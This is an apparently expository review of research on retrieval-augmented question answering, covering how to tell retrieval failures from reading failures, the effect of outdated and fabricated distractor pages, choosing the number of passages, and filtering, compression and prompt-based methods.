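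A further rerun, in which the model is told which documents to use, can help explain an error labelled as distraction. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models two gold documents among 16 distractors and told them which two to use. The hint raised accuracy on the MuSiQue dataset by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the gold documents were in the last third of the prompt. On the questions the hint corrected, the models could combine the evidence but had failed to pick it out. The hint also shrinks the search from 18 documents to two, so the gain is an upper limit on the accuracy the models lost by overlooking evidence.

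To check the labels, two people reviewed 94 failures. They agreed with each other every time and with the procedure almost every time (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers could see the procedure's labels, which may have made agreement more likely. Where they disagreed with the procedure, it had labeled the case a retrieval failure even though another page in the results contained the same information.

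### What went wrong on fast-changing facts

Hu and colleagues applied the procedure to 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks, taken from three existing datasets. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with web search and 48.6% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 64.6%.

Most of the failures that the researchers reviewed involved a fault after retrieval (interpretation or distraction). For GPT-5.4, 88.9% had such a fault and 27.8% had an earlier one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main post-retrieval fault, although interpretation errors became more common on the harder datasets.

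These percentages are based on few cases. Together with the reported significance tests, they correspond to 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 had the evidence in 13 of its 18 failures, and Gemini had it in 20 of its 26. GPT-5.4 got 43 questions wrong in all, and the researchers probably excluded most of the other 25 because the reference answer or the grading was at fault.

The choice of questions may also favour this result. Nearly half came from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it, so the search results for these questions are likely to point to a wrong answer.

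### Which distractors did the damage

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues built a second test with fixed pages for the same 144 questions. Every prompt contained the gold pages. All conditions except the first added up to 20 distractors of four kinds:

- Outdated pages gave an answer that used to be right.
- Off-target pages answered a slightly different question, such as which artist has won Album of the Year most often when the question was about everyone who worked on the albums. Many were newer than the gold page.
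- Republished pages were outdated pages with a new date.
- Fabricated pages were copies of gold pages with a name or number changed.

The republished and fabricated pages carried invented web addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which the last condition hid along with all the genuine ones.

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Gold and outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% |
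| Gold, outdated and off-target | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| All kinds, with addresses | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| All kinds, without addresses | 34.0% | 34.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini lost about six points with outdated pages alone and nearly 37 with the full mixture without addresses. The number of distractors was similar throughout. In a separate check on 64 questions with outdated pages, neither increasing their number from 5 to 20 nor moving the gold page made a significant difference. The kind of distractor therefore seems to explain the drop.

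In earlier benchmarks of changing facts, almost all the distractors were outdated pages, so a model could do well by answering from the newest page. This strategy fails when an off-target or republished page is newer than the right one.

Hu and colleagues tested what the models relied on by swapping labels between pages while leaving the text unchanged. Swapping the dates of gold and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of gold and adversarial pages lowered it by 23.6 points. They conclude that models judge evidence more by surface signals than by content.

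Relying on a page's date and address is partly sensible. When two pages disagree about who holds a job now, the date is often the best evidence available, and a careful person would also distrust a page from "totally-real-news.info". But anyone can forge a date, and a respectable-looking address proves little. With the addresses hidden, readers may not always be able to tell a good fabrication from the original. Two people checked 30 questions and could still identify the right answer in all of them, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the others may be ambiguous. Asking a model to judge each page before answering recovered part of the loss from adversarial pages.

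### Is retrieval or reading the bottleneck?

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It tested six open-weight agents with the same retriever on the same 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with about 100,000 documents. People had marked the documents that were sufficient to derive each answer, about three per question.

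Accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1% across the six agents and correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with recall, the share of relevant documents an agent had found within 25 searches. With only six agents, this correlation is a rough guide. The amount of text an agent read was almost unrelated to its accuracy (a correlation of 0.16), and the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, searched the least.

Comparing agents on the same question gives stronger evidence. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others did not. Agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

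Liu and colleagues call a wrong answer a *retrieval gap* if the agent found no gold document and a *utilization gap* if it found at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52 to 64% of errors for five of the six agents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, utilization gaps were slightly more common. These counts include runs that ended without an answer, many because the agent had filled its context window. Among runs that produced an answer, retrieval gaps fell to 39% of errors for Tongyi DeepResearch and 24% for Kimi.

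The high correlation between recall and accuracy explains why one agent did better than another, but it does not show that the agents read well. Accuracy would follow recall closely even if every agent misread a quarter of what it found. In the within-question comparison, agents that found a gold document still failed 26% of the time.

A difference in counting doesn't explain why the two studies disagree either, because each study's rule favors the opposite of its conclusion. Liu and colleagues attribute an error to the reader once the agent has found one gold document, even if it needed three, which should make reading look like the larger problem. TREK's first step requires all the necessary information, which should make retrieval look worse.

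The questions are a more likely explanation. BrowseComp questions require an agent to work through a chain of clues. One asks for the state bird of a state that the agent must identify from details such as the height of its capitol and the year its governor married. Kimi checked one candidate state after another and arrived at Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and answered with a Himalayan bird. The right page is hard to find, but once an agent has it, few other pages offer a competing answer. For a question about a club's current coach, any search for the club's name will find pages about its coaches, but most of them will be out of date.

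Search quality matters in TREK too. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial search service, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Both lower scores are below the 48.6% it scored without search, so poor results led it to abandon answers it would otherwise have got right. Reading was the main bottleneck for the two models that Hu and colleagues diagnosed only because those models already had good search. GPT-5.4's drop may also reflect how well it works with OpenAI's search tool, since Qwen3.8-27B did about as well with Tavily (40.3%) as with OpenAI's search (42.4%).

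The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that the term "retrieval failure" can be misleading. All six agents used the same retriever, but the average share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference came from their queries. In more than half of the retrieval gaps, the agent never reached even a loosely relevant document. Replacing the embedding model would probably have been the wrong fix.

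Hu and colleagues say their findings differ from those of two earlier papers, but neither paper contradicts them much. They cite *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) as identifying retrieval as the main bottleneck, but that paper attributes failures to diverse sources with no single dominant cause. It also records only the earliest fault in each failure, so it would not count a reader that was going to be misled anyway.

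In the other paper, by Zhang and colleagues, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, did as well with 16 distractors as with the gold documents alone. Without reasoning mode, models did much worse, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.5% to an average of 23.3% on MuSiQue. But the questions came from encyclopedia articles and invented news events, and the test did not include newer pages with rival answers to the same question, so it does not show whether a model that resists these distractors would also resist a republished page.

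The evidence so far is therefore consistent with both sides being right about different questions. Retrieval limits accuracy when facts are hard to find, and reading limits it when facts are easy to find but have many competing versions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) fits this pattern, since the best agents it tested on questions about 800 varied PDF documents remained nearly 20% below what was possible with perfect retrieval. No study has yet settled the matter by running both kinds of question through the same system with the same labels.

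For someone building a system, the labels from that system matter more than either average. Jiao and colleagues provide some evidence that correct labels help repair failures. Their system diagnoses a failed run and then repairs only the faulty part, for example by rewriting the query after a retrieval error or repeating the reasoning after a reading error. It repaired 22.1% of failures when its diagnosis matched that of a stronger model, and 10.5% when it did not. The advantage held within every type of error, so it did not arise only because easily diagnosed errors are easier to repair.

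### Diagnosis without a reference answer

TREK's procedure needs reference answers and gold pages, which a system in daily use does not have. *Sufficient Context* offers a simpler check that needs only the question and the passages. Context is *sufficient* if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the passages. A wrong answer points to the reader if the context was sufficient and to the retriever if it was not.

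Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A second passage saying that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* therefore calls relevance alone "the wrong thing to measure".

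A language model can make this judgment. The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer matched 81%, and this method requires a reference answer.

The definition requires a plausible answer, which need not be true, so a passage stating that Munich is the capital of Germany is sufficient. If the reader repeats it, the check would attribute the error to the reader, even though the collection contained a false document. Contradictory passages count as insufficient unless the context shows which to believe. The Riverton Hawks failure could therefore be attributed to either the retriever or the reader, depending on whether the judge noticed that one article was about the youth team.

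The check also revealed problems in the test data. On MuSiQue, where the passages come with the questions, 55.4% of the sampled questions had insufficient context. An evaluator who treated every wrong answer there as a reading error would wrongly attribute some errors to the reader when the passages lacked the necessary evidence.

Even with insufficient context, the leading models of 2024 answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly. They had learned some of the answers in training and guessed others, such as those to yes-or-no questions. Sometimes a passage supplied part of the information needed and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question asked about the star of the film *Claudine's Return* and the role she played in a television comedy. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model had to supply from its training.

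The models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, and they abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. Blocking every answer given with insufficient context would remove correct answers as well as wrong ones, a trade-off that rules for abstention need to address.

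### When the retrieval labels are wrong

Low recall can also wrongly suggest that the retriever failed, because in many datasets annotators marked one passage per question and never searched the rest of the collection. Alinejad, Kumar and Vahdat (2024), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Component in LLM-Based Question Answering Systems*, give the example of a question about where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*. The retriever returned a passage that correctly placed them in Tulsa, Oklahoma, but its recall was zero because the annotators had marked a different passage about Tulsa.

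In another case, the retriever found the right paragraph about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but from a 2016 version of the Wikipedia page instead of the marked 2017 version. The two differed only in how many people had since won the prize, which was irrelevant to the question.

High recall can also hide a fault. A model was asked where most of Africa's oil and gas is found. Recall was perfect because the model received the marked passage, which was about Nigeria. But it also received a passage about the Horn of Africa, and it wrongly named both places.

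Alinejad and colleagues suggest judging the retriever by its effect on the answer. The same reader answers once from the retrieved passages and once from the gold passages, and a language model checks whether the two answers match. In a test on 2,889 questions with one retrieved passage each, judging the retriever by recall gave the wrong result on 500 questions, compared with 101 for the new method. With ten passages the counts were 161 and 154, so the new method had almost no advantage. Ten results are much more likely than one to include the gold passage, so incomplete labels cause errors on fewer questions.

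Matching answers can also mislead, because the reader may have been able to answer without the passages. GPT-4 could probably name the first Nobel laureate in physics unaided, yet the method would credit the retriever. Running the question without passages shows whether the reader needed them.

Searching the passages for the answer's exact wording also overrates the retriever. Muthyam points out that short answers such as "South" or "5,000" appear in many unrelated passages, so he counts a hit only when the passage comes from the right source paragraph. TREK's comparison of key facts avoids both problems but requires a language model to read the retrieved pages.

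A builder can estimate how complete the labels are by looking at the questions where the retriever supposedly found nothing. If the reader answers many more of them correctly than it does with no passages at all, unmarked passages are probably supplying the answers. In the study by Alinejad and colleagues, the system answered 66.6% of questions correctly with one passage, although recall was only 49.8%, so it must have answered at least one question in six without the marked passage, either from memory or from another passage. In the within-question comparison by Liu and colleagues, agents that had found no gold document answered just 2.2% correctly, which suggests that very few useful passages were left unmarked.

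## Choosing and filtering the passages that reach the model

When distractors cause many of a system's wrong answers, the simplest repairs are to give the model fewer passages, reorder them, or filter out the ones that look useless. Each of these can also deprive the model of a passage it needed.

### How many passages to include

Accuracy often rises and then falls as k, the number of retrieved passages, grows. Extra gold passages bring diminishing returns, and accuracy starts to fall when the harm from extra distractors, which mislead the model, outweighs that benefit.

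Leto and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared BGE-base, which keeps one vector per passage, with ColBERTv2, which keeps several. They scored the Mistral model's reply by the share of accepted answers it contained.

| k | BGE recall | Score with BGE | ColBERT recall | Score with ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 46.7% | – | 46.7% |
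| 1 | 7.2% | 37.9% | 12.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 45.3% | 21.4% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 51.4% | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| 10 | 27.9% | 56.8% | 32.1% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 35.5% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 62.6% |
| 100 | 53.0% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 58.4% |

With ColBERT, the score peaked at ten passages and was about six points lower at 100. With BGE, it levelled off at around 20. The margin of error is just under two points, so the scores for similar numbers of passages are often too close to tell apart.

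A small k can still hurt performance. The reader scored almost nine points lower with a single BGE passage than with none. The prompt told it to use only the search results, so a bad passage displaced knowledge from its training. A small k can also miss the gold passages, which often rank low. Across three datasets, their median rank was between 7th and 13th, and a quarter of them ranked below 20th.

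Systems that show their sources have another reason to keep k moderate. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, 69.6% of the reader's citations were necessary to support its statements when it had one passage retrieved by ColBERT. The share fell to 57.0% with ten passages and 28.7% with 100.

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that accept long prompts, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a strong retriever, the accuracy of all four rose at first as passages were added, then either fell sharply or levelled off. These models date from 2024, and later ones may handle more passages. Most of the models in Cao and colleagues' 2025 tests generally kept improving as k grew towards 100. In TREK, raising the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 made no significant difference to GPT-5.4-mini. The best k therefore depends on the reader and the retriever, and a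 value copied from an older system is likely to be wrong.

### Why better retrievers leave harder distractors

On Natural Questions, the embedding model e5 retrieved 90% of the relevant passages in its top 40, compared with 73% for BM25. Yet Jin and colleagues found that as more passages were added, accuracy peaked earlier and fell faster with e5 than with BM25. Taken alone, this could mean that e5 had already found the useful passages, so later ones had less to add.

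A controlled test ruled this out as the whole explanation. The researchers gave each model one fixed gold passage and a growing number of distractors from e5, weaker retrievers or random sampling. The distractors from e5 did more damage than those from BM25 or random sampling. Gemini 1.5 Pro coped well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

A strong retriever's mistakes are mainly passages that look like answers, whereas a weak one may rank a useless passage highly because it shares a few words with the question. This is probably why a strong retriever's mistakes can mislead a model more. Training a retriever to reject near misses does not remove the problem. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested such a retriever, ADORE. Llama-2-7B scored 56.4% with only the gold passage, 42.8% with an added distractor from an ordinary embedding model, and 40.7% when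 the distractor came from ADORE instead.

Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting on average, but their comparison did not measure the net effect on answers. A good reranker also leaves fewer irrelevant passages. Suppose four of the top five passages are distractors with an average distracting-effect score of 0.4, and reranking leaves two with an average of 0.6. The average rises, but the total falls from 1.6 to 1.2, and the prompt gains two useful passages. The finding is no reason to avoid rerankers, but builders should retest the reader after adding one.

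### The order of the passages

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Cuconasu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model one gold passage and 18 distractors, followed by the question. It scored 37.8% when the gold passage was next to the question, 23.5% when it was first, and 18.0% when it was in the middle.

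Jin and colleagues used this weakness to limit the harm from distractors by putting the highest-ranked passages at the two ends. For k passages, the one ranked i goes to position

(i + 1)/2 if i is odd

k + 1 − i/2 if i is even

With five passages, the order becomes 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Reordering made almost no difference when few passages were retrieved, but it consistently improved accuracy when there were many. The test covered two models of 9 and 12 billion parameters, two retrievers and two datasets.

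Current models probably no longer neglect the middle to this extent. Hu and colleagues placed the gold pages at the beginning, middle or end of prompts with up to 20 outdated pages, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 59.4%, 57.8% and 60.9% respectively. With 64 questions, the best and worst positions differ by only two answers. A penalty as large as Llama-2-7B's would almost certainly have shown up, but one of a few points could have gone undetected. Cao and colleagues also found that order usually mattered little. Reordering is easy, so it is worth trying with a large k, but it is unlikely to help much.

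### Do random passages help?

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages could improve accuracy by up to 35%. Leto and colleagues found that no kind of added noise gave better results than the gold passages alone, though this conflicts with the first result less than it seems to.

Cuconasu and colleagues first gave four small models one gold passage, then added either random Wikipedia passages or hard distractors from a retriever, always with the question at the end of the prompt. These are the scores with eight added passages.

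| Reader | Gold only | Random, then gold | Gold, then random | Hard distractors, then gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.4% | 56.1% | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| MPT-7B | 21.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% | 19.4% |
| Phi-2 | 44.4% | 42.6% | 38.1% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 43.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

Only MPT-7B, which had done very badly with the gold passage alone, gained from eight random passages. Llama-2-7B gained at most 2.2 points and Phi-2 at most 1.8 with other numbers of random passages before the gold one. Random passages between the gold passage and the question hurt every model except MPT-7B.

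The 35% comes from a second experiment with ordinary search results. Llama-2-7B scored 18.7% with four retrieved passages and 25.3% with 15 random passages placed before them, a gain of less than seven percentage points. Reddit posts and meaningless strings of words also helped, so the benefit cannot have come from the content of the added text. The researchers suggest that extra text may keep the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens, though they did not regard this explanation as definitive. When they added random passages to the gold one, the entropy of the attention, which measures how widely it is spread, roughly tripled.

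The random text may also have compensated for a weakness in the set-up. The models ran in a compressed 4-bit form and were prompted to extract an answer of at most five tokens. A Llama 2 model of the same size scored 80.9% with gold passages when tested by Leto and colleagues, compared with 56.4% in the table. Their experiments used a different version of Natural Questions and a looser prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

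Leto and colleagues placed their extra passages after the gold ones, an arrangement in which three of the four models in the earlier study also got worse. They did not test noise before the gold passages, where the disputed gains appeared. The losses in their closest test were also small. Mistral scored 50.7% on ASQA with gold passages alone, 49.9% with added passages from around fifth to tenth place in the search ranking, and 49.2% with added passages from around 95th to 100th. The margins of error overlap, so this test does not show that noise consistently hurts performance.

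Later tests do not support padding prompts with random text. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by seven points in NoisyBench and gpt-5-mini's by 1.5 points in MUDDLE. Random passages still usually do much less harm than hard distractors, as the earlier study found. A filter should therefore focus on passages that resemble an answer, which are also the hardest to tell apart from gold passages.

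### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose a retriever returns ten passages for a question, two of them gold, and a filter then removes 80% of distractors and 10% of gold passages. On average, 1.8 gold passages and 1.6 distractors remain. Precision rises from 0.20 to about 0.53, while recall falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

A filter that keeps each gold passage 90% of the time may not improve the answers. If a question needs two gold passages and the filter's mistakes are independent, the filter keeps both only 81% of the time.

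The benefit also depends on how much the distractors were hurting the reader. Suppose that the needed passages are in the unfiltered prompt for 80% of questions. An easily distracted reader answers 70% of those questions correctly and 20% of the rest. A robust reader manages 78% and 28%. After filtering, both readers answer 80% correctly when they have the evidence and 30% when they do not. These invented figures give the following overall accuracies:

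| Reader | No filter | Filter, one passage needed | Filter, two passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily distracted | 60.0% | 66.0% | 62.4% |
| Robust | 68.0% | 66.0% | 62.4% |

For example, when one passage is needed, filtering leaves the evidence in place for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of questions, and accuracy is 0.72 × 80 + 0.28 × 30 = 66%. The same filter raises accuracy by six points for one reader and lowers it by two for the other. When questions need two passages, it barely helps the first reader and lowers the second's accuracy by more than five points. A filter that helped an older model can therefore reduce accuracy after an upgrade.

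### Entailment and corrective retrieval

Yoran and colleagues proposed filtering passages with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. The reader first answers the question using the retrieved passages. If the passages do not imply that this answer is correct, the system discards them and uses the answer the reader gives without them.

In the *General Hospital* example, the passage about Jason Gerhardt does not imply that he plays Jason, so the system should fall back to the unaided answer, Steve Burton. In experiments, this method prevented irrelevant passages from lowering accuracy, but it also discarded relevant ones. Such losses are likely when the evidence is indirect. A passage may supply only one of two facts that the answer needs, or express the answer in a way that the inference model does not recognise. The user then gets an answer from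 the language model's memory, which is least reliable for recent or obscure facts.

An entailment filter also does little to keep out false passages. The passage "The capital of Germany is Munich" implies the answer "Munich", so it passes the check.

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different fallback, a web search. A small model scores the relevance of each retrieved passage. If at least one score is high, the system cuts the passages into short strips and drops the irrelevant ones. If every score is low, it discards all the passages and searches the web. If the scores fall in between, it combines the retrieved passages with web results.

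Running a second search when the retrieved passages score poorly can help if the original collection lacks the answer, which filtering can't fix. But if the scoring model underrates a gold passage, the system may replace it with something worse. A second search can also add errors, since GPT-5.4 was less accurate with results from Tavily or DuckDuckGo than with no search. And because the scores measure relevance, a false passage about the right subject may still score well.

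### Asking a model which pages to keep

A capable model can compare pages and consider their dates and sources. Hu and colleagues tested this on TREK's fixed pages. In the first call, the model lists the pages to keep. It is instructed to remove pages that are irrelevant, outdated or untrustworthy, or that fail any requirement in the question. It may keep any number of pages, and if it lists none, the system keeps them all. In a second call, the same model answers from the remaining pages.

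The researchers compared this filter with a reranker that keeps ten pages. The reranker multiplies a relevance score by a weight for the page's date:

w = 2^(−(d/365)²)

Here d is the number of days between the page's date and the end of the year the question is about. An outdated page can therefore easily get a high weight from the reranker if it is republished with a later date. A genuine page from 1 March has d = 305 and a weight of 0.62, while an outdated page republished with a date of 1 December has d = 30 and a weight of almost 1.

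The next table shows the results, including those for a method that extracts evidence from each page. With gold pages alone, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1%. "All kinds" includes fabricated pages and outdated pages with false dates.

| Reader and method | Outdated | Outdated and off-target | All kinds, with addresses | All kinds, without addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, all pages | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
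| GPT-5.4-mini, reranked | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, filtered | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, extracted evidence | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, all pages | 63.9% | 61.8% | 43.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reranked | 63.2% | 56.3% | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, filtered | 64.6% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, extracted evidence | 58.3% | 60.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |

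When some pages were false, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% with web addresses visible, which is 21 more correct answers out of 144. When the distractors were only outdated or off-target, filtering lowered the score more often than it raised it, but the changes were five questions at most and may be due to chance. Reranking lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a small amount.

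Filtering helped less when the web addresses were hidden, raising scores by about nine points for GPT-5.4-mini and eight for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the filter's success therefore probably came from addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". Since a real deceiver would choose a more plausible address, the results without addresses are a better guide to how well filtering would work in practice. Even after filtering, both models scored about 27 points lower than with gold pages alone.

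This helps explain why filtering failed for Li and Ouyang, whose distractors were all true. False pages do far more harm than true distractors, so removing them can be worth occasionally losing a gold page.

The results for a third reader, GLM-4.7-Flash, are unreliable because the paper reports two conflicting scores for it with filtering. In the main results, filtering cut its score from 34.8% to 19.8% with all kinds of distractor present and addresses visible. The appendix gives the filtered score as 41.4%, which would be an improvement.

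The two figures fit 24 correct answers out of 121 and 24 out of 58, a difference of 63 questions. SealQA supplied 64 of the questions, and the filtered score on it was 1.6%, or one correct answer. Most likely, the model produced no usable output for the other 63, and one calculation counted these as wrong while the other left them out, though the paper does not explain the discrepancy. On the other two datasets, the score went from 31.0% to 28.9% and from 57.7% to 63.2%, which gives little reason to think that the model chose pages badly. Missing outputs are still failures for the user, and an extra call creates another opportunity for them. A builder should count them separately from wrong answers.

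### Compressing the passages

A compressor shortens passages instead of choosing among them. The simplest kind cuts text to fit a token budget, which can remove the answer, as happened in Bala's test.

The extracted-evidence method in the table is a more careful kind of compression. In the first call, the model records the most useful passage from each page, the answer it supports, and whether it addresses the question directly. In the second, the model compares these records and answers the question without seeing the pages. The method gave no clear benefit in any condition. GPT-5.4-mini's score with visible addresses fell from 43.1% to 35.4%, close to its score with hidden addresses.

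A possible reason is that the records left out the addresses. The paper's method description mentions dates and sources, but the extraction prompt has no field for either. Without this information, a fabricated page could look as credible as a genuine one. This explanation is uncertain because Qwen3.8-27B's score hardly changed in the same condition. Still, compressed text should keep each passage's date and source, because the reader may need them to choose between conflicting claims.

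### Filtering inside the model

Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, keep the retrieved text out of the prompt altogether. A separate encoder turns each token of the passages into a vector, and a small trained component, the gate, decides how much each vector should influence the reader. For token j, with vector c_j, the gate computes

g_j = σ(W·[c_j; h] + b)

Here h is the reader's internal state at the last token of the question, [c_j; h] joins the two vectors end to end, and W and b are values learned in training. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The system multiplies g_j by a second learned weight, m_j, which depends only on the token's position among the passages. It then updates the reader's state:

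h_new = h + α × LayerNorm(Σ m_j g_j c_j)

LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard size, and α is a learned constant. During training, a penalty on the average gate value encourages the system to use few tokens. The original model stays fixed.

With Qwen2.5-14B, *ReFilter* averaged a word-overlap score of 35.6 on four sets of general questions, compared with 33.3 for the same model without retrieval. It avoids a long prompt by giving the model the passages as a single added vector. But that vector must represent up to 768 tokens of text, so exact names and figures could easily get lost.

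It is unclear how much the filtering itself contributes. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the gate lowered the average score by 0.81 points, while removing what the paper calls the token-level importance mask lowered it by 3.03. This mask appears to be the set of position weights m_j. If so, most of the benefit comes from weights that are the same for every question. Training could make these weights favor the top-ranked passage if it tends to be the most useful, but they could not identify a particular passage as irrelevant.

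The formula also suggests that when all the passages are useless, the gate can change the mix of retrieved information but can hardly turn it off. Even if the gate gave every token a value near zero, LayerNorm would scale the sum back up, and α does not depend on the question. This design would therefore need a separate way to skip retrieval. Like masking attention heads, the method also requires access to the model's internals.

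### Screening the whole set

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) uses a small classifier, the Sieve, to detect sets of retrieved documents in which one contains the answer and another is misleading. If the Sieve estimates the probability of this at 0.5 or more, the system declines to answer. Otherwise the documents go to the Sage, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to answer, or to decline if the evidence is missing. The Sage has about 54 times as many parameters as the Sieve, so rejecting a set early saves time.

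On 491 medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for DTA-chatQA, an earlier system that also learned to abstain. But when the documents supported an answer, the system attempted fewer questions (86.2% against 91.4%) and got a smaller share of those attempts right (46.0% against 50.9%).

The Sieve discards the gold document along with the misleading one. By the study's definition, every set with a misleading document also contains the answer, yet the scoring counts abstention as correct. Abstaining may suit a medical tool whose users can consult an expert, but in most other systems it would waste evidence the retriever already found.

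Won and colleagues therefore tested a way to recover the answer. When the Sieve flags a set of five documents, the system removes each document in turn, checks the remaining four, and passes a cleaned set to the Sage. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 86.7% on 113 flagged questions, and from 38.0% to 94.3% on 71 questions about recent news.

These gains may not carry over to real search results. If one document names the right person and another names the wrong one, removing either leaves a consistent set, so consistency alone cannot show which to keep. The researchers made the misleading documents by altering correct sentences and expanding them into full documents, which may have made them easier for the Sieve to detect. The Sieve was trained on documents with a substituted answer but also detected other kinds of distractor, so it may have learned to detect contradictions or just the style of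 generated text. The method would also be less reliable when two false documents agree, since removing one leaves the other in place.

### Choosing k and a filter threshold

The best k and the best filter depend on each other. A filter that removes most distractors makes it safer to retrieve more passages, so a builder should tune the two together on questions that played no part in developing the system:

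1. Collect several hundred questions typical of the system's users, including some that the collection cannot answer. Mark the passages each question needs, and set aside half of the questions for a final test.
2. Retrieve the top 50 passages for each tuning question and save them with their scores. Every later comparison can then use the same search results.
3. Decide what a wrong answer costs. One simple score is the percentage of correct answers minus c times the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Suppose one setting gives 70% correct and 20% wrong, and another gives 66% correct and 10% wrong. With c = 0 the first is better, but with c = 1 the second wins by 56 to 50.
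4. Run the reader without a filter at k = 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Include zero, because a few poor passages can be worse than none. If several values are too close to separate, choose the smallest, which is also the cheapest.
5. Run the filter on the top 10, 20 and 50 passages at four or five thresholds. For a filter without a numerical threshold, vary how strict its instructions are. At each setting, record the final score, the number of distractors left, and the share of questions that keep all their needed passages.
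6. Repeat the best few settings with a false passage added to each prompt. If false passages are a realistic risk, a setting that loses a point or two on ordinary questions may still be the better choice.
7. Compare the best filtered setting with the best unfiltered one on the questions set aside in step 1. Keep the filter only if it improves the score by enough to justify the extra time and cost.

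Step 5 needs 15 runs to cover three pool sizes and five thresholds, or 4,500 reader calls for 300 tuning questions. The filter can score each passage once and reuse that score at every threshold, unless it scores passages as a set. The builder should repeat the procedure after any change to the retriever or the reader, since a better retriever may leave harder distractors and a better reader may no longer need the filter.

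## Instructing and training the model to use passages selectively

Filters remove some distractors before they reach the model, but others always get through. Developers can change how the model uses the remaining passages by rewording the prompt or training the model further. Rewording takes little effort, but its gains have been small and uneven. Training has produced larger gains but has sometimes weakened the model's other abilities.

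### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

An instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped models solve school arithmetic problems in 2023, but similar instructions have helped less with retrieved passages. They made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo or a small Qwen model. In *RAG-Stress*, however, permission to use prior knowledge reduced the harm from misleading evidence.

In *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) warned models in the prompt that the retrieved context "may or may not be helpful" and told them to answer from their own knowledge if it was unhelpful. All seven models tested still did worse with distracting context than with none, but they usually lost much less than they gained from a gold passage.

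The researchers credit this wording for losses being smaller than in earlier studies. They did not run the same test without it, so the difference could also come from the models, passages or scoring. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more vulnerable than the open models on common-knowledge questions, so the generally stronger models did not follow the instruction more reliably there.

Lee and colleagues tried a longer prompt, designed for finding and reasoning over documents in a large context. With hard distractors, it raised Qwen3-4B's average NoisyBench score only from 24.6 to 25.0, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 41.6 to 42.2. Three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt or build up notes on useful strategies also helped little. Noise could mislead these methods too, and they sometimes discarded information needed for the task.

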